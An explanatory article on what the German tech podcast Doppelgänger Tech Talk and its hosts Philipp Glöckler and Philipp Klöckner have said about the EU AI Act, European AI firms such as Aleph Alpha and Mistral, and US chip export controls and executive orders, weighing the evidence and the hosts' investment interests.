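# Philipp Glöckler and the podcast Doppelgänger Tech Talk on AI regulation in Europe and the United States

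## What is Doppelgänger Tech Talk, and how can its views on AI policy be known?

Doppelgänger Tech Talk is a German-language podcast about the technology business. Its hosts are Philipp Glöckler and Philipp Klöckner, whose near-identical names presumably explain the title. Twice a week, they usually spend one to two hours discussing news from large technology companies, start-ups and the stock market. Much of that news now concerns artificial intelligence (AI), so they also discuss the laws and trade rules that governments in Europe and the United States apply to AI companies.

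In *Doppelgänger*, the show's description on the audio platform Audible, Glöckler and Klöckner put their audience at "more than 50,000" people. They do not seem to update the figure often, since the same sentence appeared in the show's feed in July 2025 and on Audible in May 2026. In a spring 2022 interview for the marketing conference OMKB, Klöckner said that the show had started that year with about 25,000 listeners per episode, that its best episode had reached just under 40,000, and that the hosts wanted to double the starting figure within the year. A claim of 50,000 a few years later is therefore believable, though nobody outside the show appears to have confirmed it. Klöckner also said that 90 percent of the listeners were men, which annoyed him.

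MyPodcastData's statistics page, *Doppelgänger Tech Talk*, listed 479 episodes in late July 2025. On Apple's German charts for 28 July, the show ranked second among marketing podcasts, ninth among business podcasts and 99th overall. On Spotify in Germany, it ranked ninth in business and 195th overall. By this rough measure, it is a leading show in its field but a modest one among German podcasts overall. By 2 May 2026, the hosts had reached episode #558, which fits their twice-weekly schedule.

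Each episode is a conversation between the two hosts. Klöckner told OMKB in 2022 that they had never invited a guest or made an episode shorter than 45 minutes, although he thought guests and short episodes made podcasts grow. In an earlier interview, from about March 2021, OMKB reported him as saying that the hosts followed no clear editorial line and that he sometimes stammered because he had no script. Both hosts were active on Clubhouse, an invitation-only app for live audio conversations that was briefly popular in Germany in early 2021. Klöckner said the attention they got there brought journalists to the podcast, which until then had mostly reached people in marketing and technology.

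Doppelgänger Tech Talk has no editorial line, so it doesn't take a position on a law as a newspaper does in a leading article. Each of its two hosts may have commented on the law, but they may have disagreed, and a comment may be only a half-finished sentence.

Glöckler and Klöckner's description of the show lists the big American platforms, antitrust, shares, digital marketing, cloud software, crypto and the creator economy, but not AI or its regulation. Still, much of the 2 May 2026 episode was about AI, including cancelled data centres, one company's copying of another's model, and the effect of AI costs on Meta's share price. The hosts tend to discuss policy as the business pages do, in connection with a particular company or deal.

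### The hosts and their interests

Glöckler has been an entrepreneur, a consultant and an executive, according to the show's description. A conference biography, *Co-Founder Lollipod.de*, lists two companies he co-founded, neither of which is an AI company: Avocadostore, an online marketplace for sustainable products, in 2009, and Lollipod, a podcast marketplace, with Phillip Grote in 2022.

Klöckner, whom listeners know as Pip, comes from online marketing. He was a product manager and then chief marketing officer at the price-comparison site Idealo, and later helped the Berlin start-up builder Rocket Internet set up online marketplaces. According to DIGITAL X's *Doppelgänger Podcast*, a speaker biography, he has worked with more than 100 start-ups, about a dozen of which became unicorns (private companies worth at least a billion dollars). Since 2017 he has advised private equity funds,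 which mostly buy established companies, and venture capital funds, which buy stakes in young ones. He also invests his own money in start-ups as an angel investor.

AI has since become his main subject as a speaker. OMR's *Philipp Klöckner*, a page from the organisers of a Hamburg marketing festival, advertises his explanations of why the AI industry is growing so fast and how that growth helps and harms the economy and society. His opinions on AI are easier to find than his co-host's, and his financial interest in how governments treat technology companies is more visible.

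### Four terms

Four terms from AI policy come up again and again in the subjects the show covers.

The AI Act is the European Union's regulation on artificial intelligence. It has been in force since August 2024 and applies in stages. Science Media Center's *KI-Regulierung und deutsche Umsetzung des AI Act*, a briefing for journalists, gives its formal name as Regulation (EU) 2024/1689 and uses the wording of the official title to describe its purpose as harmonised rules for artificial intelligence.

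A general-purpose AI model, such as the large language model behind a chatbot, is one that people can use for many different tasks. Under the AI Act, its developer has duties separate from those of a company that builds the model into a product.

Export controls are government limits on selling certain goods abroad. Here, the term refers to US limits on sales of advanced AI chips to China.

Digital sovereignty means Europe's ability to run essential technology without depending on foreign suppliers, though some people use the term more loosely. Anke Obendiek, who researches the subject at the Universität Wien, describes it as how Europe can become more self-determined in digital matters. Germany's federal government published a speech on the AI Act in which the speaker likewise wanted the country to develop, provide and safely use digital technologies in a self-determined way. A country could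 meet that looser standard and still buy a good deal of its technology from abroad.

### Why an investor's stake matters

All four can change a company's value. If the US government bars Nvidia, the American designer of the chips that much of the AI industry runs on, from selling its best products in China, Nvidia loses customers and its shareholders may lose money. If the AI Act gives model developers more paperwork, the cost may hurt a small start-up more than Google. If European authorities decide to store their data only with European companies, those companies gain business without having to compete on price. Anyone who owns shares in these firms, or advises a fund that does, has a financial reason to like or dislike the rules, regardless of their merits.

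Klöckner has been fairly open about his business interests. He told OMKB in 2022 that in the podcast's first episode he had named Amazon as his largest holding, at about a third of his portfolio, and had promised never to sell it. He said he had sold all of it the week before the interview because he expected a bad year for online retail. OMKB introduced him as a member of the supervisory board of HomeToGo, a holiday-rental company. In OMR Podcast's *Digital-Experte Philipp "Pip" Klöckner über Gorillas, Frank Thelen und Atomkraft*, he discussed his investment in Gorillas, a grocery-delivery start-up. None of these interests is tied specifically to AI regulation, and the Amazon sale shows how quickly such information goes out of date. The show's description does not list either host's current holdings.

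The German hosting company IONOS is a better test case, because digital sovereignty is close to its business. In the same 2022 interview, Klöckner said that the law might one day require companies to keep certain data inside the EU, that this would help IONOS further, and that other corporations would fight it. He was treating a possible regulation as a reason to believe in a company, as an investor would. According to the show notes on MyPodcastData, the podcast advertised tickets in August and September 2023 for the IONOS Summit in Berlin, where Klöckner was to give a keynote. His favourable remark came more than a year before the advertisement, and there is no sign that either led to the other. Still, a listener who hears Klöckner argue for European cloud services would want to know about both.

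The hosts and sponsors both benefit when technology companies do well. In August 2024, for example, the show also promoted a webinar by LIQID, a wealth manager, on why professionals invest in venture capital.

Klöckner's interests don't all favor opposing regulation, since a rule that hurts an American chip company may help a European cloud company. He has also worked with firms of twenty employees, so he may know better than most commentators what a compliance rule costs them. Because he has a stake in the outcome, readers have reason to ask for his argument as well as his conclusion, and to check the argument separately.

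In the show's description, Glöckler and Klöckner link to a disclaimer and urge listeners to read it before they buy shares or other securities without doing their own analysis. This warning protects listeners who might trade on a tip, but it does not help them judge whether a host's opinion of the AI Act has anything to do with his portfolio.

### What the evidence can bear

The best evidence of a host's opinion is a recording in which he states it, or a transcript of one. Listeners can tell from the voice who is speaking, and usually from the minutes before and after whether he means it, is joking, or is repeating what a newspaper wrote. The show appears to publish no transcripts, and neither host seems to have given a published interview on AI regulation. However, the audio is free and the hosts publish time stamps, so anyone who understands German can check a single claim in a few minutes.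 Checking every episode would take far longer. The three episodes from 25 April to 2 May 2026 ran for 105, 70 and 92 minutes, and at that length two episodes a week add up to roughly 150 hours a year.

The next sources are the hosts' own posts, their Monday newsletter and the interviews they give elsewhere. A signed post makes clear whose opinion it is, but its tone can mislead. Klöckner told OMKB that his exchanges on Twitter always carried a lot of sarcasm, criticism and scepticism, and that LinkedIn was more civil because people there are at work. A joke of his about Brussels on Twitter would therefore need more careful reading than a paragraph on LinkedIn.

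How well an interview records a speaker's views depends on the editing. OMKB published the 2022 conversation with Klöckner as questions and answers. The interviewer asked whether governments outside China might force breaks into endless video feeds to make them less addictive. Klöckner thought it unlikely but would not rule it out. He said it would be a little unfair to treat TikTok harshly after leaving Facebook alone for so long, and that restricting access would not solve the problem because society had to learn to use social media responsibly. He also called regulators' growing attention to Facebook's owner, Meta, justified. The transcript preserves his reasons and a qualification that a one-line summary would probably have dropped. But the conversation was about social media and took place months before ChatGPT appeared, so it hardly supports any conclusion about his position on the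 AI Act.

Graf and Junker De Neui (2026), in *AI Updates und Irrtümer mit Pip Klöckner (K#634)*, an episode of their business podcast Kassenzone, summarise a conversation with Klöckner. He had expected large language models to lose importance but now considered them central to future business models. He also warned that companies change more slowly than the technology does. The opinions are Klöckner's, but the summary is in someone else's words, which makes it weaker evidence than the interview itself. Regulation is not among the topics. Anything either host has said about AI should be dated, since such views can change, as Klöckner's did.

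The last source is the show notes, the published descriptions of episodes. Each has a summary of about a paragraph, links to news stories and a list of topics, most with time stamps. The notes are good evidence of what the hosts discussed and for how long. In episode #557, for example, the time stamps show that the hosts spent about four of seventy minutes on Google's secret AI contract with the Pentagon. The notes are much weaker evidence of the hosts' opinions, because the summaries mix reported news with judgments and seldom make clear which is which.

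Older notes make it clearer which host holds a view. MyPodcastData reproduces one from September 2023 in which Pip explains why he was wrong about a company called Arlo Technologies, and another in which he sets out his doubts about crowdfunding. The summaries of the three episodes from April and May 2026 are full of opinions but don't attribute any to either host by name. The summary of #556 describes Tesla's promise about its self-driving software as "a lie to buyers". The title of #557 includes a joke, which either host could have made, about Google investing in the AI developer Anthropic at a price far below what others were paying: a notary would ask whether there was a gun in the room.

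The summary of episode #519 describes Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, as a successful lobbyist in connection with American rules on AI chips. Readers can safely conclude that the episode covered Huang's influence in Washington and that whoever wrote the summary thought his lobbying had worked. But the notes have no byline, so the description might be Glöckler's, Klöckner's, or a producer's summary of a discussion in which the two disagreed.

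The word "successful" also doesn't show whether the speaker approved. An investor who wants Nvidia to sell more chips could say it with admiration, someone who thinks the chips should stay out of China could say it as a complaint, and a third person might only mean that Huang is good at his job. Each reading would imply a different position on export controls, and we would need the recording to tell which one was meant.

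## What has the show said about the AI Act and Europe's AI companies?

Neither Glöckler nor Klöckner seems to have published an opinion on the AI Act or on whether EU rules in general hold back innovation. But Klöckner has commented on Aleph Alpha, for a while Germany's best-known developer of large language models, which he thought was short of money. The show has discussed the company several times, and its notes on Aleph Alpha and other European firms are the closest thing to a view of Europe's position in AI.

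### What the Act requires

The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, before ChatGPT appeared. Parliament and the member states agreed on a text in December 2023, and the law entered into force on 1 August 2024. It sorts AI systems into four levels of risk, according to Plattform Lernende Systeme (2024), a German network of AI experts.

| Risk | Example | What the Act requires |
| --- | --- | --- |
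| Unacceptable | Scoring citizens on their social behaviour | A ban |
| High | Software that screens job applicants | Checks in several stages before the system goes on sale |
| Low | A customer-service chatbot | Telling users that they are dealing with AI |
| Minimal | A spam filter | Nothing new |

Developers of general-purpose AI models have had separate duties since 2 August 2025. They must document how they built the model, inform the companies that build products on it, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. If training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations, the Act presumes that the model poses a "systemic risk". Its developer must also test it for serious dangers, report serious incidents and protect it against theft. A week before these duties began, Kempe-Müller and Wybitul wrote in *Ein bedeutender Schritt in der KI-Regulierung* (2025) that many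 companies were still unsure of their position.

The EU had meant to help AI companies with a voluntary code of practice. The code came out on 10 July 2025, ten weeks late and about three weeks before the Act's duties took effect (Jackson, 2025, *Europe's New AI Rulebook*). Xpert.Digital, a German business blog, counted 26 signatories by the end of that month, including Aleph Alpha, its French counterpart Mistral, OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. Meta refused to sign, saying the code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the Act.

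Most of the high-risk duties were due to start on 2 August 2026. In the Digital Omnibus of November 2025, the Commission proposed delaying them until companies had the technical standards and guidelines they needed to comply. Osborne Clarke (2025), a law firm, gave the outer limit as 2 August 2028, or 2 August 2030 for systems meant for public authorities. The Commission also wanted the grace period for existing systems to cover a whole type or model, so that a company would not have to treat each unit separately. Parliament and the member states could change these proposals, so a company needs the dates in the adopted law.

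The Omnibus postponed only parts of the AI Act. Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine developers of general-purpose models up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. National authorities enforce most of the rest of the Act, and Germany was late in setting them up. The previous government published a draft law in December 2024, but drafts lapse when a new Bundestag convenes, and the next government did not produce its own until September 2025. By then, as Institut für Europäische Politik (2026) points out, Germany had missed the EU's deadline. The Federal Network Agency, which already regulates telecoms and energy networks, is to play a central part, and its new role was one subject of the Science Media Center briefing.

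### What the show has discussed

The show released episodes #383 and #384 in the last week of August 2024, less than a month after the Act entered into force. MyPodcastData reproduces the topic lists for both episodes, and neither list includes the Act. The Act is also absent from the titles of the five episodes that PodcastAI, another podcast directory, lists for 5 to 19 August 2025, although the duties for general-purpose AI had just begun. The big story that week was the launch of GPT-5.

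This is weak evidence that the hosts don't care about the Act. A title names only two or three topics out of a dozen, and in more than 550 episodes they may well have discussed a law that technology companies complained about for years. The episodes from December 2023, November 2025 and August 2026 are the best places to start looking for such a discussion, because the Act was in the news then.

The hosts discussed one complaint about EU rules in episode #390, from September 2024. Meta and other companies had signed an open letter about data protection law, which limits how companies may use personal data. According to heise online's *Open letter*, the signatories wanted "harmonized, coherent, swift and clear decisions" that would let them train AI on European data. They warned that the EU risked falling behind. According to studies they cited, generative AI could raise global economic output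 by ten percent over ten years.

Meta had a direct interest in the answer because it had paused its own training on Europeans' data. Elon Musk's X had also stopped. Fortune (2024) described one objection from privacy campaigners, which was that people who joined Facebook or Instagram years ago did not sign up to supply training material, and that the law restricts the reuse of data for a new purpose. The EU rule holding up AI development in this case came from the General Data Protection Regulation, which had applied since 2018. A host might therefore have sympathised with the letter without objecting to the AI Act.

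The show has also covered other technology rules and disputes. In episode #514, from about the end of November 2025, the hosts discussed whether platforms should be liable for financial scams. In September 2023, they opened #281 with Microsoft's decision to separate Teams, its video-call program, from its office software in Europe under pressure from the Commission's competition officials. In #383, they spent about eleven minutes on the arrest of Telegram's founder in France, which was a matter of French criminal law but raised a similar question about what a platform's owner is responsible for.

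The notes to #383 also link to a LinkedIn post in which Glöckler was looking for experts on three sets of EU rules on sustainability reporting and supply chains. He evidently had some practical reason to deal with EU rules, but his search for experts doesn't show whether he supported them.

The clearest attributed judgment in this area is Klöckner's 2022 remark that regulators were right to pay more attention to Meta. It suggests that he doesn't oppose all technology regulation. But scrutiny of Meta restrains a company that is already dominant, while some of the AI Act's duties also apply to a start-up with its first model.

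### Aleph Alpha

Jonas Andrulis founded Aleph Alpha in Heidelberg in 2019, and many German politicians and business leaders hoped it would become a German rival to OpenAI. In November 2023 the company announced a funding round of more than $500 million. According to The Decoder's *German AI startup Aleph Alpha breaks down $500 million investment package* (2024), the total was €470 million: €110 million of equity (money that investors pay for shares), €300 million of research funding and €60 million of order commitments. Only the equity, less than a quarter of the total, is what most readers would understand by a funding round.

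Klöckner was scathing about it. Aussiedlerbote, a news site, quotes him as saying that the company had added up its funding, sales and licensing agreements and promised services for "a big PR stunt". He thought the stunt was meant to prove that Germany could put together a giant AI project, but that it had proved "exactly the opposite", because nobody could raise such sums there. The English reads like a translation, so his original wording may have been a little different, but he is a named host giving a specific reason, a lack of capital.

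The argument is good for equity but weaker for funding in general. Aleph Alpha had not found a group of investors willing to pay half a billion dollars for its shares. But it told The Decoder that the €300 million came with no conditions, although only its research subsidiary could use it. If so, somebody had provided a large sum for German AI research.

On 27 August 2024 the hosts spent about two minutes of episode #383 on Pharia-1-LLM, Aleph Alpha's new model, after more than five on Ikea's second-hand marketplace. Pharia had seven billion parameters, the numbers a model learns in training, which made it small compared with the leading models of the time. Eleven days later Fortune (2024) reported that Aleph Alpha no longer centred its commercial strategy on large language models and had stopped trying to outperform OpenAI or Meta.

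It is hard to blame the AI Act for that retreat. The duties for general-purpose models were still almost a year away, and the strictest would not have applied to Pharia. As a rule of thumb, training takes about six operations per parameter for each token, or fragment of text, so a seven-billion-parameter model would need some 240 trillion tokens to reach 10^25 operations. That is several times more than developers normally use for a model of that size. The prospect of regulation may have put off some investors or customers earlier, but Andrulis's company was already competing with rivals that had far more money.

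Aleph Alpha's founder was leaving by the time of episode #528, in early 2026. *Replit & Parloa Funding*, an unofficial set of notes on that episode, includes an unattributed prediction that the name Aleph Alpha was finished because people associated it with too many bad things. The prediction concerns a damaged brand rather than a lack of capital, though a company that overstates a funding round may end up with both.

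The same notes also discuss two other German companies, Parloa and DeepL. One speaker thought Parloa, a Berlin company that sells AI for customer service, could reach a value of $10 billion if the technology kept improving. DeepL, the translation company from Cologne, was caught between Google and OpenAI after Google released free translation models, apparently to stop OpenAI from making money in that market. All three German companies are subject to the same EU rules, but the notes give a different outlook for each and attribute DeepL's difficulties to competition.

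In April 2026, Cohere, a Canadian developer of AI for businesses, agreed to buy Aleph Alpha. The Schwarz Group, which owns the supermarket chains Lidl and Kaufland, put in $600 million, and Aleph Alpha's side received 10 percent of the combined company. Glöckler and Klöckner covered the news in about the last six minutes of episode #556 and returned to it four days later in #557, from 7:20 to 16:56. It was the longest item in #557, longer than the one on Google's investment of up to $40 billion in Anthropic.

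The notes describe the segment as an analysis of the deal but give only the terms. They don't show whether the hosts thought regulation, capital, a lack of customers or the product itself had led Aleph Alpha to the deal. The segment in #557 is the first place to check.

Klöckner's earlier remark looks too sweeping after the Schwarz investment, because a German company did provide more than half a billion dollars for AI. But the money came from a single, very rich retail group, and it backed a merger in which the German developer was the junior partner. A more modest version of his claim, that Germany lacks a broad market of investors for this kind of company, still holds up quite well.

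Fortune (2026) attributed the deal between Cohere and Aleph Alpha to the weak position of countries other than the United States and China. These countries have to find a niche in the industry, depend on American and Chinese supply chains for much of their computing power, and need access to foreign technology to defend themselves against AI-powered threats. Cohere and Aleph Alpha hoped that combining would bring some progress on all three problems, none of which would disappear if the EU repealed the AI Act.

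### Mistral

The available show notes contain much less about Mistral. Those for #556 link to a report that xAI, Musk's AI company, had considered working with Mistral and with Cursor, which makes a programming tool. The hosts discussed SpaceX's planned purchase of Cursor in that episode, so Mistral may have come up in passing. Neither host appears to have an opinion on record about Mistral's early funding rounds, its 2024 partnership with Microsoft or the investment by ASML, the Dutch maker of chip-making machines.

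ASML's investment in Mistral would have suited the show, because ASML and commentators disagreed about what it meant. In September 2025 ASML paid €1.3 billion for 11 percent of Mistral and a seat on its strategic committee. Bits&Chips, a Dutch technology magazine, put Mistral's value after the round at €11.7 billion. ASML's chief executive, Christophe Fouquet, said he had not picked Mistral for being European and that any gain for Europe's technological independence was an "additional benefit". In *The Mistral deal*, van Gerven (2025) doubted this because he thought business and geopolitics had become almost impossible to separate.

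Mistral and Aleph Alpha both had to prepare for the AI Act and signed the same code, yet Mistral became worth billions while Aleph Alpha ended up with a tenth of another company. That difference is hard to explain if EU regulation decides which companies succeed, though it doesn't show whether Mistral would have grown faster under American law. Mistral was also never as independent as its admirers liked to think. In 2024, Fortune counted it among the developers that relied on large technology companies for cash and computing power.

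### Rules or money?

Germany's digital minister, Wildberger (2026), gave the Bundestag a different explanation from Klöckner's in *Rede des Bundesministers für Digitales und Staatsmodernisierung*. He described a founder from Munich whose AI made production processes up to 20 percent more efficient. He said her first customer was in the United States because the legal framework there was faster and the product was easier to put to use. This is one anecdote from a minister speaking about how Germany should apply the AI Act, but the mechanism is plausible. If a factory manager can't tell which legal duties a system will bring, it is safer to wait, and the start-up loses the sale however much capital it has.

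Konrad-Adenauer-Stiftung, a foundation close to Germany's Christian Democrats, cites a count of 125 existing and planned EU measures in the digital sector. It argues that the number matters less than the bureaucracy created by how the EU writes its rules. Bertelsmann Stiftung's *Simplifying European AI Regulation* found a similar problem in the AI Act, where technical standards have been slow to arrive and several countries have been late in setting up their authorities.

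Uniform rules are worth much less to a company when the standards are missing and the authorities are not ready, which weakens the EU's defence of the Act. In an interview reported in Axios' *Inside Europe's AI playbook* (2026), the commissioner Magnus Brunner rejected the charge that European regulation stifles innovation. He said the Act's "guardrails" built trust, while American companies faced different rules from state to state.

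Meta (2026) goes further and calls EU regulation "a primary cause" of Europe's digital decline. It cites the fall in Europe's share of the market value of the world's technology, media and telecom companies from 30 percent in 2000 to 7 percent. Meta has an interest in lighter rules, and the dates don't support its claim. American companies had long since won the markets for smartphones and social networks when the General Data Protection Regulation took effect in 2018. The Digital Markets Act, which restrains the largest platforms, became law in 2022, and the AI Act followed in 2024.

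For developers of large models, money and computing power are the better supported explanation. Fortune noted in 2024 that several prominent American start-ups had also dropped ambitious plans after their founders took jobs at Microsoft, Google and Amazon. These start-ups could not keep up even under the American rules that Europeans are said to envy. The sums the hosts discussed also support this explanation, since Google's commitment to Anthropic could come to more than twenty times what ASML paid for its share of Mistral.

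The founder Wildberger mentioned was selling a finished product to manufacturers. That takes far less computing power than training a leading model, but the customer has to be confident of being allowed to use the product. Rules could well matter more than capital for a company like hers. Klöckner was talking about Aleph Alpha, which had tried to build its own models, and for that kind of company his explanation fits the facts better than the minister's. He may have a different explanation for companies like the founder's. OMR advertised his talk at its May 2026 festival with the question of what role Europe could still play in the race for technological leadership, but did not print his answer.

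## What has the show said about US AI policy and chip export controls?

Judging by the show notes, Glöckler and Klöckner have paid more attention to American AI policy than to the AI Act. The notes for at least nine episodes between June 2025 and May 2026 list or link to stories about American AI policy. But neither host appears to be on record with an opinion on chip export controls, on Biden's or Trump's executive orders, or on whether looser American rules help innovation. If either has given one on the show, readers may be able to find it without listening to every episode, because the podcast directory Rephonic advertises full transcripts that users can search by keyword.

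### How a chip control works

Under US export controls, the Commerce Department sets technical limits on chips, and a company must apply for a licence to sell China a chip that exceeds them. The department can refuse the licence or grant it with conditions. The Biden administration introduced the limits on 7 October 2022 and tightened them a year later. Schneider (2023), in *ChinaTalk*, his podcast on China and technology, discussed with three guests why the revision had hurt Nvidia so badly and why it had perhaps hurt ASML less.

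The main limit is a score for computing power, which officials calculate by multiplying the trillions of operations a chip can carry out per second by the number of bits in each value it works with. A chip that scores 4,800 or more needs a licence. A weaker chip may also need one if it has a lot of computing power for its area of silicon.

Nvidia designed the H20 to stay below these limits. It carries out about 148 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, so its score is 148 × 16 = 2,368. The H200, which Nvidia did not design for China, scores about 15,800. But the H20 also has very fast memory, which doesn't count toward the score. A chatbot has to read its model's parameters from memory for each token it writes, so a chip with fast memory can run a trained model well even if it is poor for training one.

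US export controls restrict the sale of chips, but a Chinese company can rent the same chips in a foreign data centre or buy them from a smuggler. The notes to episode #469, from about June 2025, link to a report that DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, had evaded the controls. The notes to episode #514 link to a report about Chinese firms that train their models abroad. Better enforcement might stop smuggling, but it would do little about renting, which is often legal.

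### Trump's changes of direction

Biden's best-known measure on AI itself was his executive order of 30 October 2023. According to Milken Institute's *Tech Regulation Digest*, it set new federal standards for the safe and ethical use of AI. Among other things, it required developers to tell the government about any model trained with more than 10^26 operations, ten times the AI Act's threshold for systemic risk. Platformer's *Biden seeks to rein in AI* described the order as the guardrails that AI companies had asked for, so its repeal may not have eased their burden much.

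Trump revoked Biden's executive order on AI on his first day back in office. Three days later, on 23 January 2025, he signed his own order, "Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence". An action plan followed in July. *Unpacking America's AI Action Plan*, a podcast by the American law firm Paul, Weiss, described the plan as a response to a race with China.

In the same week as the repeal, OpenAI and its partners announced Stargate, a plan to spend up to $500 billion on American data centres, and DeepSeek released a model that seemed to rival American ones at a much lower cost. Nvidia's shares then fell sharply. A policy podcast listed on Podfriend covered the repeal, Stargate and DeepSeek in one episode.

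Later episodes treated DeepSeek and Stargate as financial stories. According to *Replit & Parloa Funding*, the unofficial notes on #528, the hosts wondered whether the hedge fund behind DeepSeek had earned part of its 57 percent return by betting against Nvidia before the crash, though they had no evidence that it did. The summary of #558 describes Stargate as quietly falling apart, with sites in Britain, Norway and Texas cancelled.

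Trump's chip policy was harder to follow. In April 2025, *Tariffs, Nvidia’s H20 Export Control Exemption, and OMB’s New AI Guidance*, a podcast episode from the Washington think tank CSIS, covered reports that the government would exempt the H20 from the controls. The government banned the chip that same month. By August, Nvidia could sell it again if it paid a 15 percent export fee, as discussed in *H20s to China + 15% with Chris Miller and Lennart Heim* (Miller, Heim and Schneider, 2025).

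Trump defended the sale by calling the H20 an "obsolete" chip that China already had. A few months earlier, his administration had argued that the chip was too good to sell. One speaker on ChinaTalk's *EMERGENCY POD* still thought so and called the ban a big success. Miller and colleagues raised the possibility that high-bandwidth memory and chipmaking machines matter more than the H20.

China's response then made the dispute less important in practice. Chinese officials played down their interest in the H20, and in September 2025 Del Rey (2025) reported that China was "essentially banning" a new Nvidia AI chip.

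The same thing happened with the much stronger H200. In December 2025 the US government agreed to let Nvidia sell it to selected Chinese customers but kept its ban on the newer Blackwell chips (Reynolds and Modrich, *AI Chips, Global Supply Chains and Tech Policy*, 2025). *Nvidia's H200 processors* (Wolfenstein, 2026) reported in January 2026 that Chinese customs were stopping the chips, and CSIS's *The Future of Nvidia’s H200 in China* also covered Beijing's decision to block the imports. But by about March, Nvidia was receiving Chinese orders and increasing its H200 sales, according to Bloomberg's *Nvidia Says It’s Getting Orders From China*.

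PodcastAI lists five episodes of the show from August 2025, when the H20 export fee was in the news, but none of their titles mentions the H20. The audio of #483 and #484 would be worth checking.

### Do the controls slow China down?

Supporters of the controls say China's chips are still well behind. In ChinaTalk's *AI Hardware Net Assessment*, a former State Department official who had worked on Biden's National Security Council saw signs that the controls were working. He rejected Huang's claim that China was only "nanoseconds behind". If Huawei, China's main designer of AI chips, can't get the best manufacturing equipment, it makes fewer and weaker chips, and Chinese developers have less computing power for training.

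Huang argues that the ban protects Huawei from its strongest competitor. Chinese developers that can't buy from Nvidia have to buy from Huawei and adapt their software to its chips, and Huawei can use the income to develop better ones. Huang has a stake in this argument, since the controls cost Nvidia sales. Stein, in a German commentary on an interview Huang gave to Bloomberg, also concluded that the US government was unintentionally speeding up Chinese companies' technological independence. He saw this as a warning for Germany, because European companies also depend heavily on American hardware.

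The controls could weaken Chinese developers now and strengthen Chinese chipmakers later, so the two sides are partly arguing about different periods. They also disagree about what China would have done without the controls. Beijing had been subsidising chipmakers for years before 2022, and it turned down the H20 and the H200 when Trump offered to sell them. If it had wanted its own chips only because it couldn't buy American ones, it would probably have accepted. But the H200 orders in March 2026 suggest that Chinese companies still wanted Nvidia's products when they could get them. The controls therefore seem to hold Chinese developers back somewhat, and lifting them would probably not end China's effort to replace Nvidia.

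### Huang and episode #519

Episode #519 came out in December 2025, shortly after the H200 decision. The hosts spent about eight minutes on Trump's US Tech Force, a programme to recruit around a thousand engineers for federal agencies, most of them for two years. They spent about four minutes on Huang's lobbying and another four on Trump's new executive order against state AI laws.

The timing helps explain why the summary describes Huang as a successful lobbyist. He had wanted to sell more advanced chips to China, and Trump had just agreed. This was a fair description of Huang's influence in Washington, but Beijing blocked the imports within weeks, and the US permission is worth little to Nvidia investors while the block remains.

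Podcasts were part of Huang's campaign. ChinaTalk's *Notes on Jensen v Dwarkesh* lists more than fifteen appearances of over an hour since October 2022 and criticises the interviewers because almost none of them really raised chips or China. It is especially critical of John Hamre, a former deputy defence secretary, who interviewed Huang for CSIS without asking him directly about export controls. Glöckler and Klöckner at least treated the lobbying as a subject in its own right.

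### State laws and the Mythos model

Trump signed the order, titled "Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence" (Paul, Weiss, *The White House's Newest Executive Order on AI*), on 11 December 2025. It aims for pre-emption, in which federal law overrides state laws. *A Critical Look at Trump's AI Executive Order* (Hendrix, 2025) reports Trump's reason as AI companies' need for a central source of approval.

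An executive order instructs federal agencies but can't cancel a state law by itself. Trump's order therefore relies on lawsuits and funding cuts to pressure the states, according to Bloomberg's *White House AI Czar David Sacks Talks Trump's AI Executive Order*, which called the order a win for technology leaders. Olivier Sylvain, a Fordham law professor whom Hendrix interviewed, expected the order to fail in court.

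*KI Lobbying im transatlantischen Vergleich*, a paper from the Friedrich-Ebert-Stiftung, a foundation close to Germany's Social Democrats, summarizes the industry's position as opposing uniform regulation but supporting uniform deregulation. A start-up might gain a lot from having one set of rules instead of fifty, even a strict one. Anyone who cites the US as proof that looser rules help innovation would have to separate that gain from the gain of having hardly any rules.

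By the middle of 2026 the White House was taking more interest in testing AI models. On 2 June Trump signed the executive order "Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security", the subject of Paul, Weiss' *The White House's Executive Order on AI Model Testing Explained*. According to an episode description alongside AI Policy Podcast's *Is China Done with Nvidia’s AI Chips?*, the order came after a delay and was inspired by Anthropic's Mythos model. Two members of Congress, Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan, had also released a draft federal framework for AI. A federal law with a pre-emption clause could override state AI laws, which the December order could not do.

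Glöckler and Klöckner had discussed Mythos in two episodes that spring. The time stamps for #557 list "panic" among companies over the model. The last topic in #558, which got at most ten minutes, was a post by David Sacks, who had defended the December order on Bloomberg when he was Trump's AI adviser. The notes say that Sacks "demystifies" Mythos, which suggests that he thought people were making too much of the model, and whoever wrote the notes may have agreed. Trump signed the testing order a month later, so if Sacks meant to reassure people, he had not settled the matter in Washington.

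### Copying models instead of buying chips

In 2026 the hosts also spent a good deal of time on distillation, in which a developer sends a strong model a very large number of questions and trains another model on the answers. This takes far less work than building an equally good model from scratch. Chip controls can't prevent it, because all the developer needs from the other company is access to its model.

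Doppelgänger covers the subject for almost twelve minutes in #539, from about late February 2026, according to the episode's notes, *OpenAIs Rohmargen-Problem*. Anthropic had accused Chinese companies of using up to 24,000 fake accounts to distil its model Claude. According to the summary, DeepSeek was also training on banned Blackwell chips, allegedly at data centres in Mongolia. CSIS's *Inside Anthropic's Standoff with the Pentagon* attributes the claim about the chips to a senior government official, so it began as an accusation from one side of the dispute. "Mongolia" may also be a slip for Inner Mongolia, which is part of China. DeepSeek would have had to get the chips past the export ban to use them in Inner Mongolia, whereas in Mongolia it might have rented them from somebody else.

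In #556 the hosts spent about five minutes on DeepSeek's new V4 model and Chinese industrial espionage. The notes link to a report that the White House had accused China of stealing AI on an industrial scale. A week later, in #558, Glöckler and Klöckner discussed distillation for another nine and a half minutes. The linked stories covered a new model from the Chinese company Tencent and Elon Musk's admission in court that xAI had distilled OpenAI's models. His admission makes it hard to describe distillation as a specifically Chinese practice, though it doesn't excuse the use of fake accounts.

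China restricts technology deals as well. Episode #557 covered its decision to block Meta's $2 billion purchase of Manus, an AI company.

### American pressure on European rules

Trump also objects to technology rules outside the United States. *Technologiepolitik unter Trump II* (Voelsen, 2025) argued that his policy explicitly targeted European digital rules, and that the big American technology companies seemed willing to support his authoritarian plans in return for deregulation at home and abroad. *On European digital sovereignty and platform regulation with Marietje Schaake* (Radsch and Schaake, 2025) named two of the targets, the Digital Markets Act and the Digital Services Act, which governs how platforms deal with illegal content.

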